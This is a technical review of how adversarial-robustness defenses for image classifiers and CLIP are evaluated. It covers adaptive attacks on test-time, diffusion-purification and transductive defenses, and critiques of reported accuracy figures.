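Croce and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from defense to defense, so they offer a set of recommendations instead of a standard test. With the details from their cases filled in, an evaluator can apply them in this order:

1. Measure the static base model on the same images, and record how much slower the defense is.
2. Transfer attacks from the base model, and from other robust models as well. Run APGD with several losses and keep the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including images on which the attack failed.
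3. Run RayS and Square Attack on both the defense and its base. If the defense does better only under the attack that uses scores, suspect masking.
4. Attack the full defense with APGD, differentiating through the whole inner loop, with several losses and restarts.
5. If those gradients vanish, explode or don't exist, use BPDA. Try the identity, the average over intermediate images, and a shortened loop as stand-ins.
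6. If the defense is random, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step. Score the final perturbation on fresh draws.

An attack designed for the defense should do more damage than a transferred one. The designed attacks in the original evaluations of AID-purifier and contrastive purification didn't, so those attacks needed more work.

Fixing the random seed helps separate the effects of randomness from those of optimization. With its random choices fixed, contrastive purification had 56.4% accuracy under attack instead of 58.4%. Its code also took the contrasting images from the batch under attack. When Croce and colleagues used separate images that the attacker couldn't access, the defense didn't beat its base model, even under transfer attacks.

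They don't rule out test-time optimization, and they suggest that its extra computation might become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more. None of the nine defenses has shown this.

### Test-time defenses for CLIP

Recent work has moved to vision-language models, especially CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to turn images and text into vectors, called embeddings, so that an image's embedding is close to its caption's. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It needs no training on the particular classes, but it has almost no adversarial robustness.

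*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) divides the defenses into those that change the training, those that update the model at inference, and those that change only the image or its embedding. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested defenses of the first kind and reports that two established methods of fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples each reduced its average clean accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.5% to between 40% and 42%. Under attacks with a budget of 1/255, the fine-tuned models had an accuracy of 27% to 29%.

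Xing and colleagues propose test-time counterattacks (TTC), which need no training. They start from an observation about noise. Let $f(x)$ be the image's embedding and $n$ a small random perturbation. The relative drift is

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

and it is unusually low for attacked images, an effect they call "false stability". If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, TTC adds only the random noise. Otherwise it runs a few PGD steps to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. This needs no label, but nothing directs the embedding toward the correct class.

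With TTC, average accuracy under attack rose from 2.7% to 39.2% at 1/255 and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. The attack was ten steps of PGD on CLIP without TTC, because Xing and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know what the user does at test time. This is a transfer attack from the static base model, the second step in the list above. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have circumvented defenses like TTC before.

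TTC also added 2.5 and 2.1 points to the two fine-tuned networks. Hedge Defense gained a similar amount under transfer attacks but lost it when the attack accounted for the defense.

Later papers build on the same signal. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the counterattack, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a 52-point average gain at 1/255 against an attacker who is also unaware of the defense. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) finds that attacked images drift more than clean ones under stronger noise, and uses this difference to decide when to switch a defense on. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defenses degrade sharply under stronger attacks, and sets the size of its correction by how much drift increases from weak to strong noise. An attacker who knows about such a signal can add it to the loss and search for images with normal drift.

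Rankings from these tests aren't stable either. On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues measured 28.8% for TTC and 12.4% for a version of anti-adversaries adapted to CLIP. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, gives 18.4% for TTC and 78.5% for anti-adversaries. Its CLIP model has higher clean accuracy, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but if the tests measure robustness, a change of model shouldn't put the weaker method 60 points ahead.

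### ATAC and the label inside the attack

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the image's embedding directly. It embeds five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, and compares each embedding with the original. If the differences point in similar directions (average cosine above 0.85), it treats the image as attacked and moves the original embedding by seven times the average difference.

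The reported average accuracy across 13 datasets is 80.9% under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, but only 60.2% on unaltered images. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The reported robust accuracy is therefore at least 20 points too high, even without a better attack.

Su and Balogh give a plausible explanation. An ordinary attack pushes the embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals what the correct class is. Suppose CLIP misclassifies a clean image and the correct class trails by 1. PGD pushes it down to −11, and rotating the image undoes part of the push, so the rotated copies average −7. The difference is 4, and moving seven times that far back puts the correct class ahead by 17. The defense now gets an image right that CLIP got wrong before the attack. (The published formula moves the embedding the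 other way, which would make the attack worse. This is presumably a sign error, but an evaluator should check the code.)

They tested this explanation by changing the attack, without telling the attacker anything about the defense. The averages are for six datasets:

| Attack on CLIP | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 54.1% |
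| PGD that only moves the embedding, without using the label | 37.5% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

Accuracy rises when the attacker may change every colour value by half its range, which is one of the clearest signs that an attack is failing. Just aiming the attack at a chosen class removes more than half of the reported robustness, so that figure doesn't hold even against an attacker who knows nothing about ATAC.

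ATAC's accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.2% on the same six datasets at 4/255, about 21 points lower than under PGD. Much of the gap is probably because AutoAttack returns images that the model already misclassifies unaltered, so they contain no adversarial perturbation that ATAC could use to recover the label.

### Adaptive attacks on the CLIP defenses

Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC with full knowledge of how it works. ATAC has no random component, and the only part without a useful gradient is the threshold that switches the correction on. They replaced this threshold with a steep but smooth curve and tried two strategies, one that keeps the correction off and fools plain CLIP, and another that switches it on and makes the corrected embedding wrong.

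The strategy that switches the correction on was more effective, reducing average accuracy across six datasets from 79.7% to 7.7%, compared with 24.6% for the strategy that keeps it off. These averages are calculated from the published results for each dataset, because the averages printed in the paper are slightly different and don't match its own rows. For TTC, an attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed themselves reduced accuracy from 16.5% to 1.1%. Some of that drop may be due to a change in settings, since the 16.5% comes from their original test with a counterattack budget of 4/255, while the settings listed for the new test give 2/255.

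ATAC's 7.7% would be a respectable result if it held up under stronger attacks. On the same six datasets, the two fine-tuned versions of CLIP average 6.8% and 7.6% under PGD, and their clean accuracy is only 33% to 34%, compared with 57% for ATAC. But the adaptive attack took only ten steps of 1/255, barely enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and it appears to have used 240 images per dataset, judging from the percentages.

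Su and Balogh count the attack's running time in ATAC's favour because attacking ATAC takes 0.65 seconds per image, more than four times as long as attacking TTC. At that rate, a 1,000-step attack would take about a minute per image and a little over four hours for 240 images, which is practical for any serious evaluation.

ATAC's own designers ran its adaptive tests, and a team with a competing method produced the figures for TTC. Neither defense seems to have had an independent re-evaluation comparable to the 2022 study. A good first test of ATAC would be to run the attack that switches the correction on for at least 1,000 steps, both with and without a chosen wrong class. The test would count every image that CLIP with ATAC misclassifies before the attack as a failure.

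## Testing purification with diffusion models

Of the nine defenses, only score-based purification kept a substantial part of its robustness. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), applies the same idea with a longer chain of steps. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a classifier that had no adversarial training. Later attacks reduced this to between 40% and 47%, mostly by using better gradients.

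### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure first adds noise to the input $x$ in a single step:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the time $t^*$ goes from 0 to 1. For this budget, DiffPure adds noise up to $t^*=0.1$, then runs the diffusion model backward in 100 steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image, and DiffPure removes some of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Because each run draws new noise at the start and at every step, the same input produces different purified images.

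At $t^*=0.1$ the added noise has a standard deviation of about 43 levels per colour value, five times the attacker's 8. Nie and colleagues expected this noise to drown out the perturbation, and proved that adding noise never moves the distributions of clean and attacked images further apart. But their theorem doesn't establish how quickly the distributions approach each other. A full 8/255 perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.17. With noise added, the clean and attacked images are therefore still about ten standard deviations apart, and an ideal detector given both originals would confuse them less than once in a million tries. Much of the perturbation survives the noise, so the robustness depends on what the denoiser does with it.

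More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image's content. Clean accuracy fell from 91.03% at $t^*=0.075$ to 89.02% at $t^*=0.1$.

### Three ways to get the gradient

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every layer from the forward pass, and DiffPure runs a large network 100 times in a row. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 200 GB.

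Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a stochastic differential equation. The method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward from the purified image, retracing the denoising path instead of storing it. Memory use stays constant, but the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Denoising probably makes solver errors worse, because it tends to pull similar images together, so retracing the path pushes them apart. If each step shrank a small difference between images by 5%, retracing 100 steps would magnify an error 169 times.

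Lee and Kim replaced the 100 steps with what they call a surrogate process, 20 larger steps that remove the same total noise, and backpropagated through those directly. This gives the gradient of a slightly different purifier, but they tested the resulting adversarial images on the original one. PGD left 74.38% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient. Surrogates with fewer steps produced weaker attacks, leaving 50.12% accuracy with 10 steps and 62.93% with 4.

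They also used the surrogate gradient to run AutoAttack's version for randomized models. Robust accuracy was 63.60%, about 17 points higher than under PGD, so the original evaluation used a weak attack as well as a poor gradient.

The third method, gradient checkpointing, saves memory by repeating part of the computation:

1. Run the whole purification without keeping the layers' intermediate values. Save the image before each step and the noise drawn in that step.
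2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the image saved before the last step, rerun that one step with the same noise, and keep the intermediate values this time.
4. Backpropagate through the step, then discard those values.
5. Do the same for each earlier step, back to the noisy image $x(t^*)$. Multiply by $\sqrt\alpha$ to get the gradient for the input.

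The saved images and noise take about 2.5 MB for a CIFAR-10 image. Replaying the saved noise is essential because rerunning a step with new noise would produce a different path. The resulting gradient is exact for that run, apart from rounding.

### What happened to the 70.64%

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, described a checkpointing algorithm of this kind and added a second term to the loss. They worried that the classification loss alone would give a vanishing or exploding gradient after so many steps. Their extra term rewards the attack for driving the image in the backward process, $x'_t$, away from the image at the same noise level in the forward process, $x_t$:

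$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big]$$

where $d$ is a distance and $a(t)$ weights the time steps. They reported 46.88% accuracy, almost the same as Lee and Kim.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The paper reports a test set of 512 images and averages over three random seeds, but all fifteen robust accuracies in its main tables are multiples of 1/128, to within rounding. That would be very unlikely with 512 images, so the attack may have run on 128 or fewer. With 128 images, the margin of error is 8.6 percentage points.

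Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found two further problems with DiffAttack. According to their comparison of the code, it still used the adjoint method against DiffPure. It also counted an image as broken at the first wrong answer during the attack, even if that answer came from a lucky random draw. When they saved DiffAttack's adversarial images and scored them on fresh runs, accuracy was 55.49%.

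MEFA applies checkpointing to the plain cross-entropy loss. The attack saves one adversarial image per input, and a separate scoring program purifies that image with new random draws. This program can score a single run or average the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. The table shows results for DiffPure with the smaller of its two CIFAR-10 classifiers, WideResNet-28-10.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Images | One run | 50 runs averaged |
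|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 512 | 70.64% | – |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps × 20 draws | 512 | 46.84% | – |
| Kang and colleagues, as published | Adjoint, extra loss | APGD, 100 × 20 | 512 stated | 46.88% | – |
| Kang and colleagues, re-scored by Du and colleagues | Adjoint, extra loss | APGD, 100 × 20 | 510 | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | APGD, 100 × 20 | 510 | 45.69% | 42.75% |
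| Du and colleagues | Checkpointed | PGD, 100 × 20 | 510 | 43.53% | 41.76% |

When scored the same way, an attack using the exact gradient beats DiffAttack by 10 points on single runs and 19 points on averaged runs. It does so without DiffAttack's extra loss term, so vanishing gradients seem to be a smaller problem for DiffPure than Kang and colleagues thought.

The improvement over Lee and Kim's surrogate is much less certain. The single-run scores differ by 1 to 3 points, and with about 500 images, each has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Du and colleagues reran the surrogate attack on their own images and got 50.39%, but clean accuracy was 80.00%, compared with about 89% for DiffPure. They attribute the lower clean accuracy to the surrogate's larger steps. They apparently tested the shortened purifier, so the comparison isn't like-for-like.

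Averaging 50 runs also creates a different defense. It raised clean accuracy from about 89% to 93%. Under attack, averaging nearly always returns the answer that single runs give most often, so it helps on images that a single run usually gets right and hurts on images that it usually gets wrong. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how many images are in each group.

Lee and Kim's attack lowered the published figure for the larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, from 71.29% to 51.13%. *ADBM* starts from these two figures and reports 45.83% for DiffPure with a discrete-time sampler. Its attack builds on the earlier ones, and Du and colleagues list it among the attacks that improved the gradients and saved memory with techniques such as checkpointing.

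Other groups reached similar results with their own code. Wang and colleagues measured 42.54% as an average over runs, and Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% by a majority vote over ten runs. This agreement is more convincing than any single figure, though all of these attacks use gradients and could share a weakness.

### Single runs and attacks outside the norm

Kassis and colleagues blame the early figures on faulty gradients and on judging a random defense by one run per image. The first explanation fits the table well. However, using one run per image only makes the score noisy, not biased, unless the defense classifies by a vote over several runs.

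Single-run accuracy can vary considerably. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 images, it was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs averaged, accuracy stayed between 55.00% and 58.33%.

The low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues changes broad, smooth features of the image and isn't bound by the 8/255 limit, so its success rate can't be compared with the figures above. It may still matter to anyone who deploys a purifier, since real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit.

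### Other purifiers under better gradients

Lee and Kim and Du and colleagues also re-tested purifiers that earlier work had attacked with BPDA. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | BPDA | Better gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based purification | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| Guided diffusion | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO, which predicts clean colour values from nearby features | 47.18% | 0.00% |
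| Discrete diffusion, 50 runs averaged | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model, 50 runs averaged | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Lee and Kim measured 33.48% for score-based purification using 200 attack steps, almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues measured using ten.

Guided diffusion pulls the image back toward the input while denoising to preserve its content, but under attack the input is the attacker's image. Without guidance, this purifier had 87.70% clean accuracy and 38.44% accuracy under attack. With the strongest guidance tested, clean accuracy rose to 93.75% and accuracy under attack fell to 6.88%. Under the weaker BPDA attack, accuracy was between 74% and 76% for all versions, so a designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen the least robust one.

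The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 steps along the gradient of a network's output, so backpropagating through a step requires that network's second derivatives. The original network uses a piecewise-linear activation function, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the full gradient reduces to the BPDA gradient, as it does in purifiers that step along a sign. Du and colleagues trained a version with a smooth activation function, and the 6.08% applies to that version. They re-tested the original with BPDA alone and measured 53.5%. An obvious next test would be to transfer the adversarial images from the smooth version to the original.

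Attacking a shortened version of the defense sometimes works better than attacking an exact copy. When Lee and Kim repeated the full cycle of adding and removing noise five times, an attack on three rounds did more damage than an attack on all five. Even with a checkpointed gradient, an evaluator should also try shortened versions of the purifier.

This also casts doubt on Lee and Kim's defense, which purifies an image eight times with increasing amounts of noise. They report 55.82% robust accuracy, 9 points above DiffPure. The defense takes 470 denoising steps per run and averages ten runs, but their best attack used a surrogate with only three rounds and seven denoising steps. Changing the surrogate moved the accuracy by up to 7 points, so a checkpointed attack could well lower the accuracy further.

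### Denoising or hidden randomness

If an ordinary classifier has 0% accuracy under attack and DiffPure has over 40%, something in the purifier is helping. One explanation is that denoising returns attacked images to the region where the classifier works. The other is that each random run is vulnerable to perturbations in different directions, and the attacker can't predict which run will come next.

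Nie and colleagues had early evidence for the second explanation. When they made the backward process deterministic but kept the random noise at the start, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that the loss of randomness made the purifier easier to attack. With Lee and Kim's gradients, accuracy was 46.84% for the random version and 35.96% for the deterministic one. The gap shrank from 31 points to 11, so most of the apparent benefit of randomness had come from the adjoint method's failure on the random version.

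Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they revealed random draws to the attacker. When the attacker knew only the denoising noise, accuracy was 35.25%, very close to the deterministic version's score. Revealing the initial noise made little difference by itself, but it more than halved accuracy once the attacker also knew the denoising noise. Each source of randomness compensates for the other when the attacker knows only one, so neither can be credited with a fixed share of the robustness.

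The 16.80% that remained when the attacker knew every draw understates the robustness of a purifier that draws fresh noise. It would be the right figure if the noise were fixed, as in the defense Lucas and colleagues tested. If gradients from different runs are as weakly correlated as the 0.08 in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* suggests, an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the noise is drawn can get only 28% of the effect available to one who knows the draws, however many runs the attacker averages over. This estimate is first-order and assumes Euclidean steps.

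The same low correlation makes the average gradient hard to estimate. With 20 draws, the estimate has a correlation of about 0.80 with the true average. Taking many small steps partly compensates for this error, but an attack with 20 draws per step may still miss adversarial examples. Some of the measured robustness could therefore be gradient masking, even if most of it is real.

The averaged scores from Du and colleagues help separate the two explanations. A classifier that averages 50 runs gives nearly the same answer every time, so knowing its draws should help an attacker much less. Yet its accuracy under PGD was 41.76%, almost as high as the 43.53% for single runs. Unpredictable answers can't explain that accuracy, which more likely comes from the averaging itself. Averaging removes weaknesses specific to individual runs, much as the vote does in randomized smoothing. A good test would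 be to attack the averaged classifier with 100 or more draws per step and see whether accuracy keeps falling.

Some purification defenses compress an image and reconstruct it, which discards fine detail along with the perturbation. *Keep It Real* found that purifiers with realistic reconstructions were hard to attack. Realistic images may stay within the region where the classifier works, which would support the first explanation. The attacks may also have been too weak, as they were against DiffPure in 2022. Fixing any random draws in the decoder and attacking again would show how much of the difficulty comes from randomness.

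### Comparison with adversarial training

The next table compares DiffPure with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, except where it notes a smaller SVHN network from the same comparison. The perturbation budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. The adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack. DiffPure was tested using PGD with 20 draws and scored on single runs.

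| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.51% | 63.38% | 88.82% | 43.53% |
| SVHN (ResNet-18 for adversarial training) | 93.08% | 52.83% | 97.85% | 34.30% |
| ImageNet | 64.02% | 37.89% | 75.00% | 24.00% |

On SVHN, an adversarially trained network the same size as DiffPure's classifier does better still, with 60.90% accuracy under attack. The ImageNet figures for DiffPure come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is more than 8 points. Those images were also easier than average, since the undefended classifiers got 90% of them right. DiffPure has the higher clean accuracy in every row, but it loses between 14 and 20 points under attack.

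The results are closer for small Euclidean perturbations. Du and colleagues tested an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is less than a third of the ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. They measured 70.00% accuracy under attack for single runs and 77.65% when averaging 50 runs. The best adversarially trained network of the same size in Lee and Kim's comparison reached 78.80% under AutoAttack, using extra training data. Averaging helps at this budget because the correct class wins the vote across runs for most attacked images.

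Nie and colleagues also argued that one purifier can handle several kinds of attack, while adversarial training protects mainly against the kind used in training. In their tests, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 4.8% accuracy when the attacker distorted the image's geometry, while DiffPure kept 55.0%. The argument is reasonable, but the 55.0% comes from the same evaluation as the 70.64% and needs retesting with checkpointed gradients.

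Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but the trained model classifies each image in a single pass. DiffPure can use an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining, but it needs about 100 passes through the diffusion model for every image, or 5,000 if it averages 50 runs. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time use.

Evaluating the defense takes even more compute, because an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws backpropagates through 200,000 denoising steps per image. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image with checkpointing, 23 with the adjoint method and about 4 with the surrogate. It therefore makes sense to tune an attack with the surrogate before running the exact gradient on the full test set.

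Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't seem to help. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but measured this with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim put a five-step diffusion purifier in front of a classifier that had 69.03% robust accuracy by itself, and backpropagated through the whole system. Accuracy under attack fell to 58.24%, and to 52.97% when they doubled the number of noising steps.

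## Testing defenses that learn from the inputs they must classify

Most of the test-time defenses in the last two sections process each image separately. A *transductive* defense updates the model on the unlabelled images it must classify, usually a whole batch at once, and then labels them with the updated model. The attacker's images therefore also become training data. These defenses scored very high against standard attacks. Attacks designed to account for the update removed most of the gains, except in one case where the gain seems to come from secret random numbers.

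### The rules of the game

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the evaluation as a game:

1. The defender may train a base model on labelled data. The attacker knows this model, the data and the defender's method.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test images with their labels, perturbs each image within the budget, and submits the images without the labels.
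3. The defender updates the model on the submitted images.
4. A referee scores the updated model on those same images.

A defense that learns from test inputs can adapt after the attacker has chosen them, which gives it an advantage over a fixed classifier. Besides this order, three other rules can change the score, so an evaluator has to settle them before the test.

The update may depend on random numbers that the attacker doesn't know, such as a random initialization or random starting points for adversarial training. If the defender draws them after receiving the attacker's input, the attacker can only simulate the update with other draws.

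The second concerns defenses that carry state from one batch to the next, such as an updated model or stored images. The attacker may or may not be able to see this state. Chen and colleagues kept it hidden in their experiments, which makes the attack harder.

The third question is who chooses the order of the images. Usually they arrive in a fixed order, but an attacker could collect many images and arrange them into the batches that do the most damage.

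### Three defenses

*Runtime masking and cleansing* (RMC), by Yi-Hsuan Wu, Chia-Hung Yuan and Shan-Hung Wu (2020), handles one test image at a time. It searches a collection of clean and adversarial training images for the 1,024 whose internal features are closest to those of the test image, and fine-tunes the network on them with their correct labels. It keeps the updated network and fine-tunes it further for the next test image.

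*Defensive entropy minimization* (DENT), by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2021), changes only the scale and shift values in the network's normalization layers. It learns separate values for each image in six steps, and goes back to the original network for every new batch. With $p_i$ for the class probabilities of image $i$, $\bar p$ for their average over a batch of $b$ images, and $H$ for entropy, it minimizes

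$$\sum_{i=1}^{b}H(p_i)-b\,H(\bar p)$$

The first term makes each prediction more confident. The second spreads the predictions over the classes, since otherwise the network could lower its entropy by giving every image the same label.

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) allow the defense to reject inputs instead of classifying them. Their method, URejectron, trains a second network to distinguish the submitted images from the training images, and rejects submitted images that look too different. It can err by mislabeling an image it accepts or by rejecting a clean one.

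The method comes with a guarantee that holds even if the attacker may change the images without limit. It assumes that the training images and the clean test images come from the same distribution, and that some classifier in the class under consideration gives the right label to every input the attacker might submit. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, summarize the resulting bound. With $n$ training images, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most of the order of

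$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is about 10%, ignoring constants. But a large network that can memorize arbitrary labels for all its training images has a $d$ of at least $n$, which puts the bound above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't cover the networks in these tests.

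### An attack with two levels

Let $Z$ be the attacked batch, $Y$ its correct labels and $D$ the training data. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{Z}\;L\big(F_Z,Z,Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_Z\in\arg\min_F L_{\text{def}}(F,D,Z)$$

The outer problem is the attack and the inner one is the defender's training. Any change to $Z$ also changes $F_Z$, so a step that would fool the current model may not fool the model that results from it. The attacker would have to differentiate through an entire training run to account for this exactly.

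Chen and colleagues replace that derivative with repeated simulation. Their simpler method, the fixed point attack (FPA), goes as follows:

1. Start with the base model.
2. Use PGD to find perturbations that fool the current model.
3. Run the defender's update on the perturbed batch to get the next model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Return the batch that did the most damage to the model trained on it.

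With only one round, this is the ordinary transfer attack from the base model.

The greedy model space attack (GMSA) changes step 2. It keeps every model from the earlier rounds and looks for perturbations that fool all of them. The GMSA-AVG version maximizes the average loss over these models, while GMSA-MIN maximizes the lowest loss, so it concentrates on the model that is hardest to fool. Chen and colleagues gave GMSA-MIN more PGD steps as the number of models grew, because its objective was harder to optimize.

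To see why the older models help, suppose the update can produce only two models, A and B. Perturbation *a* fools A, but training on *a* produces B. Perturbation *b* fools B, but training on *b* produces A. FPA alternates between *a* and *b* forever, because each perturbation fails against the model it produces. GMSA has both models after two rounds, so it searches for a perturbation that fools both and therefore works whichever model the update produces.

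Real updates can produce far more than two possible models. The method relies on adversarial examples transferring between similar models, so that a perturbation that fools the models from ten simulated updates will probably fool the model from the real one. It can fail if the real update produces a very different model.

### What the new attacks found

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues evaluated the static models by running AutoAttack on them directly. The "transferred" column uses AutoAttack examples made on a static model. They tested DANN, a standard method for adapting a network to new data, as a defense. DANN trains a network from scratch on the labelled training set and the unlabelled test images, and pushes it toward features that look the same for both.

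| Defense | Static model | AutoAttack, transferred | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, normally trained base | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| RMC, adversarially trained base | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust of seven bases | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| DANN, normal training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 8.6% |

The results for DANN are the best evidence for attacking all the models. FPA left it with 54.0% accuracy, which would have been remarkable for a model without adversarial training, but GMSA-AVG reduced that to 5.5%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, GMSA-MIN reduced accuracy the most, to 6.2%, while GMSA-AVG left 79.4%, so an evaluator should run both. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on the same attacks, reports a similar pattern for RMC+, a variant of RMC. With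 a normally trained base on MNIST, RMC+'s accuracy was 80.7% under FPA, 27.1% under GMSA-AVG and 3.4% under GMSA-MIN.

FPA was already enough against the original RMC. The earlier results also contained a warning sign that was visible without a new attack. With the normally trained base, RMC's accuracy rose from 93.1% on clean images to 97.6% under plain PGD, which means the attack failed. A likely explanation is that RMC's collection contains training images attacked in much the same way. An attacked test image may then find neighbours with the same kind of perturbation and the correct label, which would reveal its class.

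With an adversarially trained base, RMC scored about 5 points below the static model on CIFAR-10 and 29 points below it on MNIST (58.8% against 87.7%). Chen and colleagues used only 1,000 images per run, but they repeated the test five times, and the CIFAR-10 gap stayed near 5 points. They attacked the static model with AutoAttack and RMC with a PGD-based attack, which doesn't favour the static model because AutoAttack is usually the stronger of the two.

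### How DENT lost its 20 points

When Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on seven networks with DENT, the networks scored 21 to 27 points higher than they did without it. This agrees with the gain of more than 20 points that DENT's designers had claimed. Under the new attacks, the effect of adding DENT ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

PGD on the static network did about as well as FPA and GMSA without simulating the update, because it searched for inputs that the network misclassified with high confidence. For each image, the attack ran PGD 14 times, five times toward any wrong class and once toward each of the nine wrong classes, and kept the result that the network misclassified most confidently. DENT makes predictions more confident, so it tends to reinforce such a label. AutoAttack's examples often lie just past the decision boundary, as in the neural ODE test,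 so a small update can restore the correct label.

The remaining gain of a point or two may not be real. It was measured on 1,000 images, and the static networks were tested with AutoAttack while DENT was tested with PGD, which often leaves accuracy slightly higher than AutoAttack does.

DENT's small gain became a loss when Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose the order of the images. The attacker could collect up to 256 images, sort them by label and submit them in batches of 128, which lowered DENT's accuracy to between 2.5 and 7.7 percentage points below that of the static networks. DENT still kept an accuracy of between 35% and 52%, nearly all of it from adversarial training, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they describe DENT as completely broken under this rule.

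The second term of DENT's objective probably explains the drop. A sorted batch contains only about five of the ten classes. If every prediction is correct and confident, $H(\bar p)$ is about $\ln 5=1.61$. Spreading the predictions evenly over all ten classes would raise it to $\ln 10=2.30$, so DENT lowers its objective by giving some images wrong labels.

### Tests of the rejection method

Chen and colleagues tested URejectron on ten classes of German traffic signs, using batches of half ordinary and half adversarial images. It worked as intended against transferred PGD examples, but the C&W attack produced examples with smaller perturbations, which URejectron accepted and the classifier got wrong. URejectron also rejected every image in a batch that they had only brightened slightly, although the classifier was right on 98.9% of them.

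Palumbo and colleagues report robust accuracy of 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10 against a version of GMSA that targets the rejection rule. For CIFAR-10, they chose the confidence setting that gave the defense its best score. The defense rejected nothing at that setting, and its accuracy was near zero at the others, so the rejection rule didn't help on this task. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because these networks don't meet its assumptions.

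### Retraining after the attack

Chen and colleagues also report a positive result, which they call somewhat surprising, for transductive adversarial training. In this method, the defender waits for the attacked batch and then adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random numbers. Their attacker first trained ten such networks and attacked all of them with GMSA. The defense's accuracy was 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and 94.3% on MNIST, compared with 45.3% and 86.6% for a single fixed network under AutoAttack.

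The CIFAR-10 defense makes 110 passes through 50,000 training images, with a ten-step attack inside the training, before it labels a single batch. This takes tens of millions of gradient computations, even though the model is a small ResNet-20.

It isn't clear that learning from the batch contributes anything. Chen and colleagues describe retraining "using fresh private randomness" but don't say how the unlabelled images enter the training loss. Palumbo and colleagues later separated the effect of the test images from that of the randomness by training networks with and without the images explicitly included in the loss. On CIFAR-10, both versions had 51.6% accuracy under GMSA. On MNIST, including the test images lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%.

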